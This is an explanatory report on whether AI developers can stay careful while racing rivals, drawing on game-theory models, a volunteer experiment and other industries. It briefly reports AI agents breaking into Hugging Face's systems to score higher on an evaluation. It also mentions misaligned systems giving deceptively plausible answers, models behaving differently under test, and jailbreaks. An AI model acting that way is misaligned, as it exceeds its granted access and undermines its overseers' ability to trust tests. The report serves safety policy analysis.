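# Can careful AI developers prevent accidents and misuse while competing with others?

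## What the question asks

A general-purpose AI model is a single computer program that can write text and code, analyse images, answer expert questions and do many other tasks. A developer makes one by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so few companies do it. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their newest models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

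A model that writes good software can also write malware, and an agent acting on its own can cause accidents. Some AI companies say they can manage these risks. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can bring the risks of AI to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Eli Lifland (2026) replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and, since the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, probably an international agreement too. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes a doubter inside a leading company, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer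 means it to pursue) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Part of it comes from words like "careful" and "safe", which different people apply to different things.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

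*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides accidents further into mistakes and misalignment. A mistake occurs when the system does not know that its outputs will do harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment occurs when the system knows that its developer did not intend what it is doing. The paper argues that ordinary testing should work about as well against an AI system's mistakes as against human ones, but that a misaligned system might give wrong answers that hold up under inspection. The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what a system knows, which researchers cannot yet determine with any confidence, so "accident" is the safer word where the cause is unclear.

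Misuse is deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A man who generates a fake intimate picture of a former partner and blackmails her with it is misusing the image generator, even if it works as designed.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and surroundings, rather than from a single faulty system or ill-meaning user. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses nuclear deterrence as an example. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, many of them on submarines. If AI made those submarines much easier to find, a state with purely defensive aims might fear losing its means to strike back and feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve an AI system.

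For some years, most writing on AI risk used only the categories of accident and misuse. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, report Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection that this division "obscures how technologies, including AI, often create risk by shaping the environment". Both categories draw attention to the last person to act before the harm, the careless engineer or the malicious user, and so to remedies aimed at that person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the level of risk.

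Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car struck and killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to their account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Competition was therefore among the causes of the accident.

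This is why competition is hard to list as a separate harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat it as an amplifier that makes misuse, misalignment and systemic harm all more likely, and they expect most real cases to have several causes. It is also why a company can do only so much through its own engineering. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their safety plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly create alone.

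### What makes a developer responsible

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, describe a responsible AI company as one that tests its systems for safety and security as it builds them, studies their likely social effects before release, and is willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short. Their standard is that most people would consider the level of risk tolerable and the evidence for it adequate.

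A responsible developer, in this report, is a company that gives up a significant amount of money or speed to reduce harm from its AI, beyond what customers or the law demand. The definition includes this sacrifice because the question is whether such care can survive competition. Without the last condition, nearly every company would qualify. Economists have long held that well-informed buyers will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse it, so even a firm that cares only about profit spends some money on safety.

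The market rewards too little safety, for reasons that Askell and colleagues set out. Buyers of AI systems can rarely judge how safe they are, any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software. More important, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Like those pedestrians, the woman in the blackmail case was not the customer, and the image generator's developer bears none of her losses unless a court or regulator makes it pay. Even then, a company can pay only what it has, so it has little financial reason to worry about disasters larger than that. Paying only for the safety that customers notice is good business, so a developer that does this gives no sign of what it would do when safety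 conflicts with profit.

Legal requirements for AI developers vary by place. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the US state laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws. They are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with its AI Act, also covers risk assessment, mitigation and information security for the most advanced models. A precaution that is a voluntary sacrifice in one country may therefore be a way of complying with the law in another.

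Precautions disadvantage a company in several ways. Testing and research take staff and money, a safer product may perform less well (a self-driving car may have a lower top speed, for example), and a careful company will not build some lucrative products. The largest disadvantage may be delay. Anthropic recently postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much a delay hurts a company depends on the value of being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers do better in many markets. A company can also spend heavily on precautions that do not work.

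### Where a developer can act

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model. Shah and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues describe much the same set, and a developer can apply them at six points:

- Training: the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, against misuse, and to pursue what the developer intends, against accidents.
- Request filtering: separate programs screen what users send and what the model returns, mainly against misuse, though they also stop some harmful outputs that nobody asked for.
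- Monitoring: software and staff look for suspicious patterns in how people use a model, against misuse, and in what an agent does or writes while it reasons, against accidents.
- Access limits: the developer reserves dangerous abilities for vetted users and closes the accounts of abusers, against misuse.
- Security of the model file: guarding the weights against theft prevents misuse by people who would otherwise run the model with no filter or monitor in the way.
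- Isolation during tests: the developer runs an agent in a closed environment, or sandbox, so that an accident there cannot reach outside systems.

None of these measures works every time, so developers layer them in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues note that layering helps less with systemic harms than with accidents and misuse. Most of the measures also have drawbacks. Filters use computing power, access limits exclude some paying customers, and an agent in a sandbox cannot do jobs that require acting in the outside world. These drawbacks give a company under competitive pressure a reason to scale the measures back.

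Four of the six (filtering, monitoring, access limits and file security) work only while the developer keeps the weights to itself, as it does with a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so all four stop working on the day of release, though whoever runs the model can choose to put filters or monitoring back.

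### Whose systems, and how reliably

To "reliably guard" against accidents and misuse can mean preventing any serious harm from a company's own systems, or from anyone's. Amodei hopes for both, and writes that Anthropic set out to make other companies' models safer as well as its own.

One developer can become much safer while the overall risk of disaster falls only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 0.1%, the total falls to 1 − 0.999 × 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That developer's risk is fifty times lower, but the overall risk is only about four percentage points lower. This calculation assumes that the developers don't influence one another, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

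"Reliably" is also imprecise. Aviation and nuclear power work to explicit numerical limits on risk. AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, but Bengio and colleagues report that these typically contain no such limits. They also report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. For now, claims that a risk is "very small" are therefore judgements.

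Competition can defeat efforts to prevent accidents and misuse in three ways. First, it can put pressure on a careful developer to shorten its tests or drop a safeguard, because it would lose customers by delaying. Second, even if that developer keeps its standards, rivals with weaker ones can cause the harm, perhaps by serving users it turned away. Third, a rival can release an open-weight model, which no one can recall. People can run such a model out of its developer's sight and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, a short course of further training. Pressure on the careful developer threatens both its own safety record and the rest of the world, while the other two threaten only the rest of the world.

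Some people expect a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards for fear of falling behind the others. Askell and colleagues analyze this as a collective action problem. Other people, including Amodei, expect a race to the top, in which staff, customers and the public reward the company that leads on safety and so push its rivals to match it.

### What the evidence could settle

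Formal models of a race can show which conditions make cutting corners the winning choice, but not whether the AI industry meets those conditions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a pessimistic case in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Experiments with volunteers, and studies of firms in other industries such as banking, can test whether people take more risks when their rivals do. They cannot establish that the board of an AI company would respond the same way.

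A single working jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold, proves that a defence can fail, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. To compensate, Shah and colleagues give their red teams, the people who try to break a system in order to test it, advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. They still say that red-teaming measures how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, and that turning this into an estimate of overall risk needs more research. Tests of whether models behave as intended have a further weakness, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

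A thorough accident investigation can trace a harm back to a switched-off brake and the commercial worry behind it, but one case can't establish how often such accidents happen. Records of misuse may cover many cases, but they include only the abuse a developer noticed, and developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model on their own machines. Researchers can measure how capable open-weight models are and how easily their safeguards can be removed, but they can't determine from those measurements how many people will use the models for harm, because that also depends on the people.

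Companies' conduct is the most direct evidence of whether they stay careful under competition, because it shows which promises they kept when keeping them made it harder to compete. It is much weaker evidence of whether their care helped anyone else. Amodei argues that Anthropic could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company, but nobody can observe what would have happened in that world.

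## What formal models of a race predict

In most industries, companies compete without making their products ever more dangerous. Askell and colleagues give three reasons: customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. Drug companies, for example, gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they don't keep cutting back on safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that these pressures already make a drug company bear much of the cost of an unsafe drug.

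Customers, regulators and courts put less pressure on AI developers to be safe than on companies in other industries. Buyers know little about the risks, and much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Regulators also struggle to tell how dangerous a system is, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Courts and customers mostly react after something has gone wrong. If a new system suddenly put its developer years ahead of everyone else, the developer could use that advantage before they could respond.

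Competition gives AI companies more reason to neglect safety. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish will earn the most. A company that spends less on testing and more on speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. Once they have all done so, each company's expected place is roughly what it would have been anyway, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

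Collective action problems between companies, such as price wars, are often good for the public, and antitrust law forbids companies to end a price war by fixing prices. A race to cut corners on safety is different because customers and bystanders lose along with the companies. Companies could also end such a race without ending competition, by keeping to a common standard of care and competing on everything else.

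### A race between two firms

A small example shows when firms fall into this trap. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they choose the same speed, each can expect half the prize. If only one is fast, it wins with probability 0.8. But each fast firm adds an independent chance d of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. A fast firm with a careful rival therefore expects 80 × (1 − d), the careful rival expects 20 × (1 − d), and two fast firms expect 50 × (1 − d)² each.

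| One firm's choice | Its rival's choice | Expected winnings at d = 0.2 | At d = 0.5 | At d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| Careful | Fast | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 32 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

When d is 0.2, a firm does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 64 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 32 instead of 16 if the rival is fast. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms choose speed and get 32 each, with a 36% risk of disaster, although each would get 50 if both were careful.

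When d is 0.5, each firm does best by doing whatever its rival does. Both firms can now stay careful, because one that rushed would get 40 instead of 50. They could also both keep rushing, since a firm that slowed down alone would get 10 instead of 12.5. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. When d is 0.7, each firm does best by being careful whatever its rival does, so the firms need no agreement.

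The prisoner's dilemma ends at d = 0.375, and above d = 0.6 being careful is the best choice in all cases. The lower boundary is alarmingly high, since at d = 0.37 both firms would still race, with a 60% chance of disaster. The boundary is this high partly because the firms lose only the prize in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, both boundaries would be lower.

The advantage of speed matters as much as the risk. If a lone fast firm won with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, care would be a firm's best choice at any d above 0.2, whatever its rival did. Whether a company can be careful and still compete therefore depends heavily on whether latecomers can catch up in AI, a question Askell and colleagues leave open.

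In the stag hunt, a firm's choice also depends on how far it trusts its rival. At d = 0.4, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to be careful too, while at d = 0.5 a 20% chance is enough. Disagreement about the risk can destroy this trust. If one firm believes that d is 0.2, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes d is 0.5 will then race as well, because its payoff is 12.5 from racing and 10 from being careful, even though it would have been careful if the first firm had been.

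Askell and colleagues point out that one-off games like this are too pessimistic in one respect. Real companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks it.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think that AI companies or countries can't slow down describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would like everyone to stop but does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this case for racing before arguing against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.)

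The two-firm example shows that this is true only if the risk is low enough or the reward for being first is large enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same conclusion with different payoffs. In its model, two sides can either build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one or both build it, the winner may lose control of it, which is equally disastrous for both sides. If W is how good winning would be and D is how bad the disaster would be, mutual pausing can last whenever the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

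How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not enter this formula, but it does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening. A side that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good should pause if it is at least 44% sure that the other side will pause. If it thinks losing is five times as bad as that, it needs to be 71% sure. Dread of a rival's victory therefore does make restraint harder, but it doesn't make restraint irrational.

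In the two-firm example, each fast firm adds its own risk, so at high enough risk a firm should be careful even if its rival isn't. In the post's model, by contrast, only the first superintelligence matters, so a side that pauses alone does not change the chance of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further. If the same disaster strikes both players no matter who goes first, it doesn't affect whether going first is better than going second, so a higher risk does not deter racing. Whether danger makes a company more careful therefore depends on whether the company thinks its own care would reduce the danger.

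### More rivals, more hostility and more information

Companies choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability decides the race and reducing safety helps a team little.

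The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Reducing safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, which matters more if it hates to lose, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does win. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at total safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers these to zero and 60%.

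In this model, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about their capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero when neither team knows either's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

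Safety also takes money, staff and computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the market exceeds a critical size, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race for it.

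Staying in the race can be rational because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions on building it, and why some of them ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so even a selfish firm may want one.

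Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Restricting the supply of computing power could then make AGI more dangerous.

### Firms that can watch each other

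In both of those models, firms choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below that maximum and which the firms cannot change. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the smaller rate β.

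The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, holding capability back so that safety can keep up. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is smaller than this difference, the firms find racing worth the danger, and permanent pacing can't last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. When the risk exceeds this larger amount, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing can't last.

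When the risk is between those two values, either racing or pacing can last, as in the stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, the two values are 0.5 and 1 and the risk is 0.9. (When the risk changes over time, they use the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.) Both firms would prefer to pace together, but each races if it expects the other to. If its rival keeps racing, a leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing down.

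Faster progress in safety, higher risk and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up, so companies that want to pace themselves should start early. The firms in this model consider only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the losses to society.

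Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it. The rival could race undetected in the meantime and keep the lead it gained. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if firms can see each other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track their internal models.

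Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information because firms in the two models can do different things with what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot respond to each other over time, so a leader that learns of a close rival takes more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can answer a rival's burst of speed with their own, and this threat deters cheating only if they can see the cheating. AI companies release new systems every few months and can change their plans between releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. That is a reason to favour openness about internal progress.

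### How much a common rule might slow the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures the effect of competition in months. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The first lab to reach the end of this period is the most likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Slower research gives the labs more time to learn about safety, but it also prolongs their exposure to each dangerous generation of models.

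| How the labs choose their speed | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

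The labs race because each accepts delay only in return for a very large gain in safety. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers this hazard by at least 0.0025, the amount by which they discount profits that arrive a month later. A racing lab ignores the other two labs' losses, so it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. The fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0825, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

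The 18 months, the three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and they are its forecasters' judgements. Gan also assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, that computing power doubles every six months and that racing labs spend half of it on capability research. Gan then fitted the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose to spend that half. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan also fitted the productivity of safety research, using the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation based on outside risk assessments would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. From these inputs and fitted values, the model calculates the 69 months and the 6%.

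The calibration fails in some plausible cases. No strength of competition makes labs choose to put half their computing power into research if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if the target for regulated risk is above about 49% instead of 40%. Labs can still race in such cases. With a 12-month period and the original strength of competition, they would put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

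The 11.8% limit is a problem for the model because Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of only 5 to 10% for catastrophe. These estimates also cover futures without a full-speed race, so the right figure for the model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. The model still works at 25%, where a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

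### What one careful lab achieves

Gan also calculated what happens if a single lab slows down to the pace that a common rule would set. Its two rivals reduce their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve. The risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted, so in this model most of the benefit comes from removing the careful lab's own share of the danger, and little comes from making its rivals safer.

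Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm can lead by example. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps in any case, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't react. So a responsible developer can't tell from theory alone whether its rivals will follow.

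More safety work also helps less when labs are free to choose their speed. Suppose every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. Racing labs would feel safer and increase the share used for research from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race.

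Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would slow the race. If every lab published its discoveries about capability immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none could improve its chance of the prize by hurrying. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would bear the full danger that it added. The labs would then choose to slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real releases fall short of this ideal because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's model also treats catastrophe only as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out what criminals or hostile governments might do with the published discoveries.

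### Racing against misuse, slowing against accidents

A developer may fear an accident less than what a rival, such as a less scrupulous company or an authoritarian government, would do with a working system. If it believes that it would use powerful AI well and that its rivals would not, it has a reason to build it first. A developer that mainly fears accidents should want to avoid a race, because racing leaves less time to learn how to control the system. The argument for racing doesn't depend on bad intentions, and it may even appeal most to responsible developers, since they have the best grounds for thinking they are better than their competitors.

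This fear is a form of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and in their model more enmity never makes the race safer. Governments can feel this fear as strongly as companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

Suppose that hurrying raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, and that a rival's victory would lead to catastrophic misuse half the time. Hurrying then reduces the chance of misuse from 25% to 10%. If an accident would be just as bad, hurrying is worth it as long as it adds less than 15 percentage points of accident risk. But if the rival hurries in response, the chance of finishing first returns to 50% and the chance of misuse to 25%, and now two hurried developers might cause an accident.

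*Against racing to AGI* objects that racing leads opponents to race as well. It also argues that advocates of racing underestimate the dangers and may overestimate what the winner would gain. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and might share many of their values. If so, the misuse that racing is meant to prevent would be less bad than advocates of racing suppose.

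Advocates of racing reply that the alternative is unrealistic. The same post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to break out and fear that the other would. The post argues that in a stag hunt neither side wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep, so the hard part is checking compliance. That is a good answer if both sides believe the risk is high, but it gives a government that thinks the risk is tiny no reason to hold back.

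The case for racing is therefore strongest for a developer whose rivals can't go any faster, and weakest for close rivals who watch each other, such as the leading American companies. The conflict between the two fears is mostly about speed, because a developer can strengthen its safeguards against both dangers however fast it goes.

### The numbers nobody has

In all these models, whether companies can be careful and still compete depends on how likely a disaster is and how much a head start is worth. Nobody knows either number. Gan cites risk estimates of 75% for a period of rapid progress with almost no safety effort, 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 5 to 10% from the surveyed researchers. These are hard to compare because they describe different events over different periods.

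In the two-firm example, the gap between such estimates is large enough to change whether mutual care can last. It can if two fast firms would together run a 75% risk of disaster, which makes d 0.5. If they would run a 25% risk, d is about 0.13 and each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. The second result assumes a lone fast firm wins 80% of the time. If it won only 55% of the time, care would be the best choice even at the lower risk.

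Companies also act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the true risk. All these results assume that firms work out what is best for them and then do it, and only experiments and the record of real firms can test that assumption.

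## How people and firms behave when rivals take risks

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them to act as companies racing each other for technological supremacy.

### A race for a £2 prize

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and immediately earned slightly more money. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 prize, and players who tied split it.

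Unsafe moves exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, a player could gain by taking a small risk against a careful rival. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single unsafe move carried a 10% risk of a setback but turned a tie into a win. If both players chose Unsafe every time, they would still tie, but each would have a 90% chance of losing their half of the prize.

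Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's choice among six gambles, which measured taste for risk, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe in the race, but it did not.

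The researchers added the 10% group after players' behavior had differed from the model's predictions. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjust for players' age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% group, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

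Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had been safe. Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong 4.8% of the time in one version of that analysis and 11.3% in the other, and the usual threshold for significance is 5%. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

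Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence than registered ones because researchers decide what to look for after seeing the data. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is "significant" at the 5% level. In the main regressions, the response to rivals is too strong to dismiss easily as chance. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both narrowly miss significance at that level.

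Every player in the game had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. The game also differs from the AI industry. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. That might make people more careful, out of concern for others, or less careful, because others would bear much of the harm. The players were two strangers with £2 at stake, while an AI company has several rivals, a reputation and a board. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that one competitor's recklessness makes others more reckless, but it provides little evidence of how often companies would behave this way.

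### When customers want the corner cut

Studies of other industries, where much more is at stake, support the explanation Askell also gives in the talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, that corner-cutting isn't universal because customers, courts and regulators usually make safety worth paying for. But the studies also show that customers can push firms to be less safe.

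In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations must compete on service, and most drivers want to pass. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to that station the following year. A station that also does repairs could lose a customer worth thousands of dollars this way.

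Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this increase means that each additional competitor led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Busy areas might have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and looked for signs of cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when more stations were nearby. The effect appeared only in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests are easier to manipulate. Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. New York's inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but this didn't stop the lenient testing.

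These stations competed to give customers what they wanted, even though this harmed everyone who breathed the air. A developer that refuses dangerous requests is in a similar position when a customer wants an answer that would harm someone else.

### Airlines, reactors and hospitals

Airline passengers, by contrast, want the plane to be safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower. At 1980s rates, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was at least as strong when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it probably isn't just that good managers are better at both profits and safety. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines,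 and Rose found no clear link for the largest.

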